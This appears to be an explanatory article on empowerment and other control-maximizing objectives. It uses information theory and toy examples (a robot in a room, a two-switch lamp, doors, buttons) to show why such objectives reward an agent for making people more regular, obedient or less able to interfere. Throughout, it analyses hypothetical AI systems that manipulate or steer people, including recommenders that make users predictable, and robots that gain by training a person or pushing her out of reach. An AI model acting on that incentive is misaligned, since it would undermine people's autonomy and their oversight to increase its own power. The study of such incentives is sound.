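# Control-maximizing objectives and the incentive to make other agents predictable

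## What is a control-maximizing objective, and what makes an agent predictable?

A control-maximizing objective is a reward that grows with how much of the future an agent's own actions can determine. Researchers in artificial life and machine learning have studied such rewards since the mid-2000s, mostly as a way to get sensible behaviour from an agent with no particular task. When other agents are present, their actions also affect what happens. Suppose a robot is crossing a room and a person is walking towards it. The robot can pass on its left or its right, and the person can step to either of those sides. If they pick different sides, the robot gets through on the side it chose, but if they pick the same side, both stop and the robot ends up in the middle of the room.

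If a person always steps to the left, the robot can determine where it ends up by going right to get through or left to stop. If the person is equally likely to step either way, the robot's choice has less effect on where it ends up, because it will be standing in the middle half the time whichever side it picks. A robot rewarded for control over its own position therefore does better around the predictable person. It could respond by avoiding people it can't predict or by learning to predict them. It could also gain by making them less variable. In *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani sketched a milder, related case in which a robot follows a person around to help but keeps some distance because people are hard to predict.

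### Measuring uncertainty and control

The standard way to put numbers on this comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Its basic quantity is entropy, the uncertainty of a variable in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a two-headed coin has 0. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because anyone who guesses heads will usually be right.

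Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. Suppose a friend flips a fair coin out of sight and calls out the result. If she always reports correctly, no uncertainty remains. If she makes a random mistake one time in ten, 0.47 bits remain, and if she calls heads or tails without looking, the full 1 bit remains. Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X, which is 1, 0.53 and 0 bits in these cases. It is symmetric, meaning I(X;Y) = I(Y;X), so you can't tell from it alone which variable caused the other.

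For control, the direction matters. Let the friend place the coin instead of flipping it, and let a receiver with poor eyesight misread it one time in ten. The coin is now a signal, and the rule that gives the probability of each reading for each placement is a channel. A friend who always places heads conveys nothing. One who places heads and tails equally often conveys 0.53 bits per coin, and no other mixture does better. That maximum is the channel's capacity:

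C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

Capacity depends on the channel and not on the habits of whoever happens to be using it.

In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, applied this to an agent's whole situation. The agent's actions A go into the channel, and what its sensors register some time later, S′, comes out. Their name for the capacity of that channel is empowerment:

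Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A;S′) = max over p(a) of [H(S′) − H(S′|A)]

H(S′) is large when the agent can bring about many different outcomes. H(S′|A) is the noise, meaning the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the action is fixed. High empowerment requires many reachable outcomes and little noise. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same sensor reading has zero empowerment, while one that can reliably bring about either of two distinguishable states has 1 bit.

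Suppose the person in the room steps at random and the robot picks each side half the time. The robot then ends up on the left a quarter of the time, on the right a quarter of the time and in the middle half of the time, so H(S′) = 1.5 bits. Whichever side it picks, it has a 50% chance of getting through, so H(S′|A) = 1 bit and empowerment is half a bit. If the person always steps left, there are only two outcomes and no noise, and empowerment is 1 bit. The person's random steps make the outcomes more varied but halve the robot's control. The loss varies between set-ups, and noise that never reaches the robot's sensors doesn't reduce its empowerment.

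Without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach. In one of the 2005 examples, an agent on an open grid can stay put or move to one of four neighbouring cells. It can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits. Klyubin and his colleagues then added a box that the agent could push. Near the box, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because the box's final position now counted as part of the outcome. When the agent could not perceive the box, empowerment returned to 5.93 bits everywhere.

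The choice of sensor, the part of the world over which an agent's control is counted, therefore matters a great deal. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) represents the sensor as a matrix that selects the aspects of the future state an agent seeks to control, and treats what other agents do as interference with that control. In the room, the sensor covers only the robot's own position. If it also covered the person's position, a person who moved when nudged would add to the robot's control much as the box did.

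Empowerment measures what an agent could do, which may differ from what it does. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, stress that the mixture of actions that attains the channel capacity is different from the actions an empowerment-driven agent takes. Such an agent calculates the empowerment of each state within its reach and moves to the state with the highest value, but it may never use the options it gains by doing so.

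*Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, a 2025 paper, lists two ways for empowerment to rise: the agent can move to a state that offers more of it, or something can change the agent or the environment. Standard reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, allows only the first. If the state includes another person's habits and the robot's actions can alter them, then making that person more regular counts as a move to another state rather than a change to the environment.

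### Why anyone wanted a drive without a task

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv devised empowerment because designers of adaptive systems had to write and tweak a new utility function, a score for how good each situation is, for every task. They were not thinking about controlling people. Living things seem to manage with something more general. Homeostasis, the regulation of quantities such as body temperature and blood sugar, is one candidate, but each lineage has had to evolve its own list of quantities to regulate. In *Empowerment*, a companion paper from the same year, they also argued that evolution can hardly teach every reaction separately through death, given how small many populations are.

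They wanted a score that an agent could compute from local knowledge and that would make sense for any body in any surroundings. Their examples were sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group, money in a bank account, and mobility in the board game Othello, meaning the number of moves open to a player. Each gives the agent more options. They summarized the idea as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." Salge and his co-authors later gave the example that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) also connects the idea to learned helplessness in psychology, the finding that people avoid, and can suffer from, situations in which their actions have random effects or none.

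The qualification "everything else being equal" matters because Klyubin and his colleagues proposed the drive as a rule of thumb for an agent that does not know what else to do. Salge and his co-authors concede that it is a poor guide to any goal that lies in a state with few options. The concern about other people's predictability is greatest where control is the main reward, or where some other reward is nearly equivalent to it.

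Several other rewards resemble empowerment, including POWER, which Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* as roughly the reward an agent could obtain from a state if it acted optimally, averaged over many possible goals. Empowerment does not depend on goals and counts all distinguishable outcomes, whether or not anyone could want them. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that an assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment can therefore prefer an interface with broad influence over irrelevant details to one that lets the person attain every goal they might hold.

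Long-horizon engagement is a reward for clicks or viewing time summed over many future steps. Control over the user can only be a means to that engagement, though the computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that recommender systems gain by making their users more predictable. A reward for accurate prediction is different again, because a forecaster does better in a regular world even if its actions have no effect on it, in which case its empowerment is zero.

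### Four ways to be predictable

"Predictable" can mean at least four different things. B denotes the side the person in the room steps to.

Her behavior may vary little overall, so H(B) is low. A person who always steps left is predictable in this way to anyone, even a bystander who ignores the robot.

The person's behaviour may instead vary little given what the robot does. For example, she might watch the robot and always step to the side it leaves free. If the robot goes left and right equally often, so does she, and a record of her steps alone looks like a series of coin flips. Her residual unpredictability, H(B|A), is the entropy that remains in her behaviour B once the controlling agent's action A is known. Here it is zero, because the robot's action determines her step.

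Both of these are facts about behaviour, which the robot may model well or badly. A stranger may step left every time, but a robot that has never met her may still put the odds at fifty-fifty. In their work on noise, Salge and colleagues write that it does not matter how predetermined another agent's behaviour is, only how well the first agent's internal model predicts it. They also separate noise that an agent can learn to predict from noise that is truly random. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, which uses the true probabilities of the environment, from subjective empowerment, which uses the agent's beliefs about them. With the stranger, the robot's objective empowerment is 1 bit and its subjective empowerment is half a bit. A robot that wrongly believes a random person is predictable will instead overestimate its control.

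Finally, the robot may observe which way she is going before it has to act. Even if she decides by flipping a coin, she may turn her shoulders before she steps. Her step is still random, but the robot can now work out what each of its actions will lead to. Salge and colleagues give the general result that average empowerment is at least as high for an agent that knows the state of the world as for one that knows only a rough context, and at least as high for the latter as for one that knows nothing about the state. In the room, seeing her shoulders turn raises the robot's empowerment from half a bit to 1 bit.

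The figures below are in bits. The two middle columns assume that the robot picks each side equally often and ignores her.

| The person | Entropy of her step | Entropy left, given the robot's action | Robot's empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin and gives no sign | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always steps left | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always steps left, but is a stranger to the robot | 0 | 0 | 1 in fact, 0.5 by the robot's model |
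| Steps to the side the robot leaves free | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Flips a coin and shows the result early | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The person who gives way and the person who shows her decision early both have a full bit of entropy, yet both leave the robot with as much control as someone who never varies. The three cases differ for the person. Showing a decision early takes no choices away from her, always giving way hands the choice of side to the robot, and being trained to step left every time removes an option she used to have. A measure of the robot's control that covers only the robot's own position has the same value in all three cases.

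### Incentives and effects

People can become more predictable around a system even if the system gains nothing from it. An incentive exists when an outcome would raise the system's reward, while an effect is a change that has happened, whether or not it was rewarded. Traffic lights, for example, make pedestrians far more predictable but have no reward that this could raise.

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) make the distinction precise with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from an agent's decision through other variables to its reward. They say the robot has an instrumental control incentive on the person's habits if changing only its decision's influence on those habits, while holding the decision's other effects fixed, would change expected reward under every optimal way of acting. Such an incentive is possible only if a path of arrows leads from the decision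 to the habits and on to the reward. If no path led from the habits to the reward, a change in her habits would be a side effect, even if every optimal robot changed them in the same way. One of their examples is a recommender whose designers do not want it to manipulate a user "into clicking more predictably."

The diagrams show where an incentive can arise, but not much about how strong it is compared with others. They still help by making us check that an outcome is both useful to the agent and within its reach, since it must be both to shape what the agent does. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with chess. A chess program would always benefit if its opponent resigned immediately, but that tells us little about how it will play if it has no way to bring the resignation about. Similarly, a robot that cannot affect people's habits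 would still do better if those habits were more regular, but it has no control incentive in this stricter sense.

A learner may not pursue an incentive even when it could. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) distinguishes between incentives that are present, incentives that training reveals to the learner, and incentives that the learner pursues. If some types of user are easier to predict than others, a content recommender has an incentive to drive the less predictable ones away. Training it only on immediate reward may keep that incentive hidden. When a system fails to pursue an incentive, the cause may be limited capacity, too little training or chance, so good behaviour in one test is weak evidence that the incentive is absent.

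Control-maximizing objectives raise three questions. The first is whether the reward favours making other agents less variable, and in which of the four ways. The second is whether any system, simulated or deployed, acts on that incentive. The third is whether anyone could tell if one did, since people also settle into habits for reasons of their own.

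## Why does another agent's unpredictability reduce control?

A lamp with two switches illustrates the loss of control. The lamp lights when exactly one switch is on, like a staircase light with a switch on each floor, and both switches start off. A robot can flip one switch or leave it alone. At the same moment, a person flips the other with probability e, whatever the robot does. The robot's sensor detects only whether the lamp is on.

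If the person never flips her switch, the lamp depends on the robot alone, and the robot has 1 bit of control. If she flips it one time in ten, the lamp ends up in the opposite state from the one the robot chose one time in ten. This is the same error rate as in the example of the receiver with poor eyesight who misreads a coin, so the robot has 0.53 bits of control. If she flips it half the time, the lamp is equally likely to be on or off whatever the robot does, so the robot has no control over it.

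The values in between follow from the definition of empowerment. Once the robot has acted, the only uncertainty left about the lamp is whether the person flipped her switch. So H(S′|A) = H(e), the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. If the robot flips its own switch half the time, the lamp is on half the time for every value of e, so H(S′) = 1, the most that two outcomes allow. The difference is the robot's control:

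Control = 1 − H(e)

The CSU Stanislaus lecture slides *Coding and Information Theory Chapter 4 Information Channels* note that this channel's capacity is greatest when the error probability is 0 or 1 and least when it is one half. A person who always flips her switch therefore doesn't reduce the robot's control, because the robot can do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done. The robot benefits equally if she always flips the switch or never does.

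The robot's gain depends on how often she flips to begin with. If she goes from flipping half the time to four times in ten, the robot gains only 0.03 bits. If she goes from one time in ten to never, it gains 0.47 bits. The incentive to make her a little more regular is therefore weakest when she flips half the time, and it grows as she becomes more regular.

*Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (Capdepuy, 2010), a doctoral thesis on control among several agents, models the same arrangement as a logic gate with two inputs. When the other input is random and the agent cannot observe it, the agent has 0 bits of control. The thesis also considers two agents that both want to control the output. If one always does the same thing, the other has the full bit of control. They can also take turns based on a signal that both receive, which gives each of them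 half a bit on average. So the robot does not need the person to leave her switch alone forever, as long as it can tell when she will leave it alone.

### Why some fixed behaviour is at least as good

The lamp example is a special case of a general result, which can be proved in a few lines from a textbook fact about communication channels. The general result is not a published theorem about AI.

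Let B be the other person's behaviour, and suppose that it is random, that the robot cannot observe it before acting, and that it does not depend on the robot's action. For each thing b that she might do, the robot faces a different channel from its actions to its sensor. Since it cannot tell which of these channels it has, it faces their average, with each one weighted by the probability of b. The textbook fact is that mutual information is convex in the channel. For a given mixture of actions, an average of several channels conveys no more information than those channels convey on average. A set of lecture notes, MIT's *Convexity and related notions*, gives a short proof, which in the notation used here runs:

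I(A;S′) ≤ I(A;S′,B) = I(A;B) + I(A;S′|B) = I(A;S′|B)

The inequality holds because the outcome and the person's behaviour together give at least as much information about the robot's action as the outcome alone. The next step splits that information into what her behaviour provides by itself and what the outcome adds once her behaviour is known. The first part, I(A;B), is zero because her behaviour and the robot's action are independent.

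Now take the mixture of actions that attains the channel capacity when she behaves at random. The left-hand side is then the robot's control in the random case. The right-hand side is an average, over the things she might do, of the information that this mixture would convey if she always did that thing. None of those amounts can exceed the robot's control in the corresponding fixed case, C(b). An average cannot exceed its largest member either, which gives:

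C(random) ≤ average of C(b) ≤ largest C(b)

So at least one of the things the person sometimes does would leave the robot with at least as much control if she always did it. The proof is the same whether B stands for a single move or a long sequence of moves.

Capdepuy proved the left-hand inequality for an agent that is uncertain about the state of its surroundings. Here the other person's behaviour takes the place of that state. The right-hand inequality is simple arithmetic. The argument also applies when no other people are involved. In one of Capdepuy's examples, a single agent stands at one end of a corridor three cells long and can step left, step right or stay. If it knows which end it is at, it can reach two cells and has 1 bit of control, but if it could equally well be at either end, it has only 0.58 bits. A control-maximizing objective gives an agent a reason to reduce any uncertainty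 that reaches its sensor, and other people are only one source of it.

The result depends on the three conditions on B. For example, a person who watches the robot and responds to it is not independent of it, so her varied behaviour may carry the robot's influence instead of blocking it. The result also guarantees only that some fixed behaviour is at least as good, and others may be much worse.

### What is different about a control objective

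The same argument works for an ordinary goal. Let u(a,b) be the robot's reward when it does a and the person does b. If she behaves at random, the robot's best option is the action with the highest average reward. That average cannot exceed the reward the same action would earn if she always did whichever b suits it best. So some fixed behaviour of hers is at least as good for the robot as her random behaviour, even if the robot keeps the same action.

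This makes the incentive very common. An agent can gain from other people's regularity without seeking control for its own sake. For example, a delivery company does better if its customers are home at regular hours, and a goalkeeper does better if the striker always shoots to the left.

Under a control objective, the incentive to make others predictable covers more of the world than it does under an ordinary goal. With an ordinary goal, noise lowers the robot's reward only if it affects something the goal depends on. If the robot has to deliver a parcel and finds its way by touch, it earns the same reward with the lamp on or off, however often the person flips her switch. If the robot is instead rewarded for its control over a sensor that includes the lamp, her flips reduce that reward by H(e) bits, even though no task requires the lamp. A wider sensor picks up more of other people's behaviour,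 so more of their unpredictability lowers the robot's reward.

The two kinds of reward also differ in how heavily they penalize rare lapses. The table compares a robot rewarded for control over the lamp with one rewarded only when the lamp is on.

| Probability that the person flips her switch | Control over the lamp, in bits | Best chance of a lit lamp |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 99% |
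| 0.1 | 0.53 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |

If a person departs from her habit one time in a hundred, the robot rewarded for control loses 8% of its reward, while the robot rewarded for a lit lamp loses 1%. If she departs from it one time in ten, the losses are 47% and 10%. The lamp robot gains the same amount from each lapse it removes, but the control robot gains more from removing the last few lapses than from removing any others.

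### Interference between continuous actions

Most things that agents control vary by degree, rather than being on or off like a lamp. Shah and colleagues developed a version of empowerment for these cases. They assume that each agent's actions slightly change the path the system would follow if nobody acted, and that these changes and the sensor noise follow bell curves. Under these assumptions, interference from other agents adds to the sensor noise.

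Suppose the robot and a person both push a trolley and the robot's sensor registers where the trolley ends up. With only this one quantity to control, their formula reduces to:

Control = ½ log₂(1 + P/(N + Q))

P is the variance that the robot's pushes can add to the trolley's position, and it depends on the robot's power. N is the variance of the sensor noise, and Q is the variance that the person's pushes add. Shah and colleagues use natural logarithms, so dividing their values by 0.693 converts them to bits.

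With P = 10 and N = 1, the robot has 1.73 bits of control if the person adds no variance. This falls to 1.29 bits at Q = 1 and 0.5 bits at Q = 9. The first unit of variance reduces control by 0.44 bits, whereas going from 9 to 10 reduces it by only 0.03, so control again falls fastest when the person is still nearly predictable. Unlike in the lamp example, the person can never reduce the robot's control to zero by being erratic, because a strong enough push still has a detectable effect.

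Q is the variance of the person's pushes multiplied by the square of her leverage, which is how far the trolley moves for a given push. Halving her leverage reduces Q to a quarter, as would halving the size of all her pushes. The robot can therefore gain by moving the trolley out of her reach, without changing her behaviour. In the simulated flock that Shah and colleagues studied, distant agents had negligible influence on one another.

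Shah and colleagues calculate Q from the nudges that would give each of the other agents the most control over its own future, within the limits of its power, rather than from how those agents have behaved. A person who could push hard but has stood still for an hour therefore counts as much interference as one who has been pushing all along. The robot gains nothing if she forms a steady habit, and in the trolley example it gains only if she loses strength or leverage. In earlier work on noise, Salge and colleagues instead estimated the interference from simulated runs of what the other agent would do, so an agent known to move in a straight line added none. An objective built on their method can reward making a person's behavior more regular, while one built on Shah and colleagues' method rewards making her less able to affect the outcome.

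### A predictable person can still be in the way

Suppose the robot can stay put or try to go through a door, and its sensor registers which side of the door it is on. If nobody stands in the doorway, the robot has 1 bit of control. If a person always stands there, both actions leave the robot on the same side, so it has 0 bits even though she is perfectly predictable.

If she stands there at random half the time, the robot has more control than if she always does. It keeps some control because it can only have reached the far side by trying the door. Let λ be the probability that it tries. It gets through half of the times it tries, so H(S′) = H(λ/2). The outcome is certain when it stays put and has 1 bit of uncertainty when it tries, so H(S′|A) = λ. The difference H(λ/2) − λ is largest when λ = 2/5, where it equals log₂ 5 − 2, or about 0.32 bits. UMass' *Problem Set 3* (2006), from a course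 on information theory, derives this figure for the same channel in its worked solutions.

Salge and colleagues call too much noise a lack of controllability and too few possible outcomes a lack of reachability. If a person blocks a door at random, an agent can't rely on getting through, but a person who always blocks it is worse because the agent can never get through.

Predictability alone is a poor guide to what the objective rewards. A person who blocks the door one time in ten is as unpredictable as one who blocks it nine times in ten (both have an entropy of 0.47 bits), but the robot has 0.76 bits of control around the first and 0.05 around the second. If the person always blocks the door, the robot would gain by making her less predictable. The general result still holds because one of her fixed behaviours, never standing in the doorway, gives the robot the full bit of control. The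 robot gains because she is out of the way, which in this case also makes her predictable.

The loss can also be larger than the person's own entropy. If there are sixteen rooms behind the door and the robot can choose which one to head for, a clear doorway lets it end up in any of seventeen places, which gives it log₂ 17, or about 4.09, bits of control. If the person blocks the doorway at random half the time, the robot's best plan is always to try for a randomly chosen room, which gives it 2 bits. One bit of uncertainty about her has reduced its control by more than two bits. How much an agent stands to gain from changing someone therefore depends on what that person can block as well as on how variable she is.

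### Watching instead of influencing

The robot can also recover control by watching, as in the room, where the person's shoulders turned before she stepped. If it sees the position of her switch before it has to act, its control over the lamp returns to 1 bit, no matter how she chooses that position. Capdepuy gives the same result for the logic gate, where the agent has 0 bits of control when the other input is random and unseen, and 1 bit when the agent knows it.

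Even an imperfect view of her switch gives the robot some control over the lamp. If she flips the switch half the time and the robot gets a glimpse of it that is right nine times in ten, its control is 0.53 bits, the same as if it saw nothing and she broke her habit one time in ten. For the robot's control over the lamp, better information about her can fully replace more regular behaviour from her.

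If the robot sees whether she is in the doorway before it decides what to do, it has 1 bit when the doorway is clear and 0 bits when she is in it. Each happens half the time, so the average is 0.5 bits. Watching her therefore gains the robot only 0.18 bits, while persuading her to stay out of the doorway would gain it 0.68.

These quantities are the three terms of the general inequality. The robot gains the difference between C(random) and the average of C(b) by seeing the person's behaviour in advance. It could still gain the difference between that average and the largest C(b) by changing her behaviour. The table gives all three terms, in bits, for a person who chooses between two behaviours at random with equal probability. Its second row is the earlier example of the robot and the person crossing a room.

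| Situation | Robot cannot see her choice | Robot sees it first | She always does what suits the robot best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp with two switches | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Meeting in a room | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Door | 0.32 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Door with sixteen rooms behind it | 2 | 2.04 | 4.09 |

In the first two rows, giving the robot a camera removes its incentive to influence her. With sixteen rooms behind the door, the camera barely helps, and an incentive of about 2 bits remains. Better observation can therefore replace influence when another agent's behaviour only makes outcomes uncertain, but not when it makes them unreachable.

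The robot also has to see the person's switch before it acts. Suppose it sees the switch only after both of them have acted, and its sensor reading includes both the switch and the lamp. It can then work out what its own action did, so the mutual information, and therefore its empowerment, is 1 bit. But it could not have chosen whether the lamp came on, and a robot rewarded for a lit lamp would still succeed only half the time. Capdepuy distinguishes two benefits of information about the surroundings. It helps an agent tell the effects of its actions apart, and it lets the agent choose actions that suit the current state. The first benefit alone can give an agent a full bit of empowerment, so a high value does not always mean that the agent can decide what happens.

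Timing matters more over several steps. Suppose the person flips her switch with probability 0.1 at each of five steps, and the robot has to choose all its actions at the start. By the end, there is about a one in three chance that she has flipped the switch an odd number of times, so the robot has only 0.08 bits of control over the lamp's final state. If the robot can look at the lamp before its last action, the only remaining uncertainty is whether she flips the switch at the last step, and the robot has 0.53 bits of control again.

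Most published calculations of empowerment use action sequences fixed in advance (open-loop). Salge and colleagues expected that letting the agent react partway through would make little difference in most scenarios, though they cite an example from Capdepuy in which it increased empowerment. In the lamp example, it makes a large difference. A robot that plans open-loop has much more to gain from a steady person than a robot that can observe and adjust, and the gap in this example widens over a longer horizon.

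## Does the objective favour others who never vary or others who can be steered?

The argument for fixed behaviour assumed that the other person ignores what the robot does. But most people respond to those around them, and someone who responds reliably is as predictable as someone who never changes. A control-maximizing objective can favour either, depending on what the robot's sensor registers.

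The entropy of a person's behaviour B splits into two parts:

H(B) = I(A;B) + H(B|A)

Her responsiveness, I(A;B), is the information that the robot's actions carry into her behaviour. The rest is her residual unpredictability, H(B|A).

### Four people with four buttons

Suppose a robot shows a number from one to four on a screen, choosing each equally often, and a person then presses one of four buttons. The table gives the split in bits for four people.

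| The person | Entropy of her choice | Responsiveness | Residual unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses the same button | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Presses the number on the screen | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Picks at random | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Acts on private reasons | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Occasional obedience adds little responsiveness. If a person follows the screen half the time and otherwise picks at random, her responsiveness is 0.45 bits, and the other 1.55 bits are residual unpredictability.

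The split also depends on what the robot does. If the screen always shows a two, the obedient person always presses two, and her record looks the same as that of someone who never varies. Only the obedient person would have pressed a different button if the screen had shown another number. The capacity of the channel from screen to button reflects this difference, at 2 bits for the obedient person and 0 for the one who never varies.

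I(A;B) can also be high when the robot isn't steering the person. If the robot notices which button she is looking at and shows that number, I(A;B) is 2 bits, even though she would have pressed the same button with the screen off. This problem doesn't arise in the table, because the robot there chooses its numbers without looking at her.

The person who picks at random and the person with private reasons have identical rows. They come apart only if the robot learns the reasons, R. Residual unpredictability then splits again:

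H(B|A) = I(B;R|A) + H(B|A,R)

The first term is the part of her choice that her reasons explain, and the second is the part they leave unexplained. If her reasons fully determine her choice, the split is 2 + 0, whereas for someone who picks at random it is 0 + 2. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a similar split of a person's influence on her surroundings into a part explained by her hidden goal and a part that comes from exploration, noise or deliberate randomness in how she pursues it. They also point out that if a hundred goals lead to only two observable behaviours, watching her can reveal at most one bit about her goal. A robot may therefore predict a person well while knowing little about why she acts as she does.

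### What the sensor registers

Suppose the robot's sensor registers only which button a person presses. Its control is then 2 bits with the obedient person and 0 with everyone else. The robot would gain nothing by getting the random person to press the same button every time. Since I(A;B) = H(B) − H(B|A), this objective favours people whose behaviour varies widely but depends entirely on the robot.

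Now suppose the person and the robot both turn a dial with four positions. Each of her buttons turns it by the button's number of quarter turns, and the sensor registers only where the dial ends up. Her presses now interfere with the robot's control. The robot has 2 bits of control if she always presses the same button and 0 if she picks at random. It also has 2 bits with the obedient person, because it can show her the same number every time. Here the objective gives the same score to someone who never varies and someone who obeys.

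If the sensor registers both the dial and her button, the robot's information has two parts:

I(A;S′,B) = I(A;B) + I(A;S′|B)

Here S′ is the position of the dial. The obedient person is worth 4 bits, 2 for her button and 2 for the dial. The other three are worth 2 bits each. This includes the one who picks at random, because subtracting her turn from the sensor reading shows how far the robot turned the dial. As with the lamp, the robot could not have chosen where the dial ended up, so the figure overstates what it can decide.

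People can also make more outcomes available to the robot. Suppose each button opens one of four doors, each with a room behind it, and the sensor registers only where the robot is. The robot can stay put or try one door. If a person always opens the same door, the robot can reach two places and has 1 bit of control. If she opens whichever door the robot asks for, it can reach five places and has 2.32 bits. If she picks a door at random, the robot gets through one time in four and has 0.5 bits.

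The table lists the robot's control in bits. The last row assumes that the robot learns the person's reasons before it acts and that those reasons determine her choice.

| The person | Sensor: her button | Sensor: the dial | Sensor: dial and button | Sensor: robot's position (doors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never varies | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Does as signalled | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.32 |
| Picks at random | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
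| Acts on private reasons | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Acts on reasons the robot has learned | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A person whose reasons the robot has learned is worth exactly as much to the robot as one who never varies. The obedient person is never worth less than either. This holds generally as long as the robot can signal to her separately from its other actions, because it can repeat one signal to make her behave like whichever unvarying person suits it best.

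The guarantee fails if she responds to the action the robot uses to control the outcome. In the lamp example, if she copies the robot, flipping her switch exactly when it flips its own, the switches are always both on or both off, so the lamp never lights. If she always does the opposite, the lamp is always lit. In both cases her action is perfectly predictable given the robot's, but the robot has no control over the lamp because she doesn't ignore what it does.

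Shah and colleagues limit each agent's sensor to that agent's own future state. They note that empowerment could in principle also measure influence over others, but leave this for future work. Extending the sensor to other agents' behaviour would keep the formula the same but also reward an agent when others respond to its actions.

### One agent's control is the other's plasticity

The button examples last one round and run in one direction. Over many rounds, the robot may also respond to the person, and mutual information alone doesn't separate the two directions of influence. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, handle this with directed information, a quantity that James Massey introduced in 1990. For two sequences of symbols X and Y, it is:

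I(X→Y) = Σᵢ I(X₁…Xᵢ ; Yᵢ | Y₁…Yᵢ₋₁)

Each term measures how much the X symbols so far help to predict the next Y symbol, beyond what Y's own past provides. Suppose the robot shows random numbers for ten rounds and the person presses each one. The directed information is 20 bits from robot to person and 0 from person to robot. If she instead picks at random and the robot shows her previous choice in the next round, the directed information is 0 from robot to person and 18 bits from person to robot. It is 18 rather than 20 because the robot's first number comes before her first press.

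In 2005, Massey and Massey proved a conservation law for directed information. The directed information from one sequence to another, plus the directed information in the other direction, equals the mutual information between them, provided one direction leaves out symbols from the same step so that nothing counts twice. Abel and colleagues extend the definition and the law to any window of time. They condition on everything before the window, so that an earlier event that shaped both sequences does not count as influence between them.

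They then define an agent's empowerment as the directed information from its actions to its observations, and its plasticity as the directed information from its observations to its actions. Plasticity thus measures how much an agent's observations can shape its behaviour. An agent that ignores its observations has no plasticity, however erratically it behaves. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, Hadi's (2026) account of a talk by Abel, describes a small experiment in which a learner chose between two slot machines. The learner's plasticity fell as it acted at random more often, and reached zero when all its actions were random.

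The proof that one side's empowerment equals the other side's plasticity only requires relabelling. Suppose the robot and the person observe only each other's actions. The robot's actions are then her observations, and her actions are the robot's observations. So the directed information from the robot's actions to its observations, which is its empowerment, is also the directed information from her observations to her actions, which is her plasticity.

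Abel and colleagues illustrate this with two poker players, Alice and Bob. When Alice has more chips, she can place more bets and so can influence more of what Bob does. More chips therefore give Alice more empowerment and Bob a higher potential plasticity.

If a robot observes only a person's behaviour, rewarding it for empowerment amounts to rewarding it for her plasticity towards it. A person who acts for private reasons may show no plasticity towards the robot and still respond closely to her friends.

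Directed information does not establish causation. If the robot reads her glance and shows the number she is about to press, the number comes before her press and predicts it, so the formula gives 2 bits of influence unless the record of her behaviour includes the glance. According to Hadi, Abel was cautious about equating the measure with causation in the sense of what would happen if someone intervened.

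### The limit on an agent's own plasticity and empowerment

The main theorem of Abel and colleagues limits how much empowerment and plasticity a single agent can have at once. Take a window with n actions, each from a set of |A| possible actions, and k observations, each from a set of |O|. Then:

empowerment + plasticity ≤ m, where m = min(n log₂|A|, k log₂|O|)

The same stretch of actions and the same stretch of observations must enter both quantities. (The preprint gives the lengths of the windows as b − a and d − c, which is one symbol short because both end points count. Over a single step that would make m zero, although one action can carry a bit.)

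The proof has two steps. First, the sum equals the mutual information between the actions and observations in the window, given everything before it, by the conservation law. Second, mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either sequence, which is at most the sequence's length times the logarithm of the number of possible symbols. In the button example, ten rounds with four numbers and four buttons give m = 20 bits. With the obedient person, the robot's empowerment is already 20 bits, so its plasticity is zero.

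Abel and colleagues also describe a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the light changes at random whatever the mouse does. In the rightmost room, the lever controls the light completely, and the rooms in between range from one extreme to the other. The mouse has the most to learn on the left and the most control on the right. In a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel (2025) wrote that "an agent that fully controls its world cannot also be surprised by it."

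The limit forces an agent to choose between learning and control only when the agent is close to it. According to Hadi, Abel explained that an agent with little of either can gain both. The limit also doesn't apply across different time windows, so an agent can learn in one window and exert control in another.

The theorem also concerns what a particular agent actually does, unlike the original definition of empowerment. Lucas and Precup (2026) give an example in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*. They rewarded an agent only for plasticity in a world with two states and two actions. It reached about 0.92 bits of plasticity, out of a possible 1, and 0 bits of empowerment in the theorem's sense. In one of the two states, its action fully determined the next state, so it had a full bit of control available there. But it always took the same action in that state, so its actions carried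 no information.

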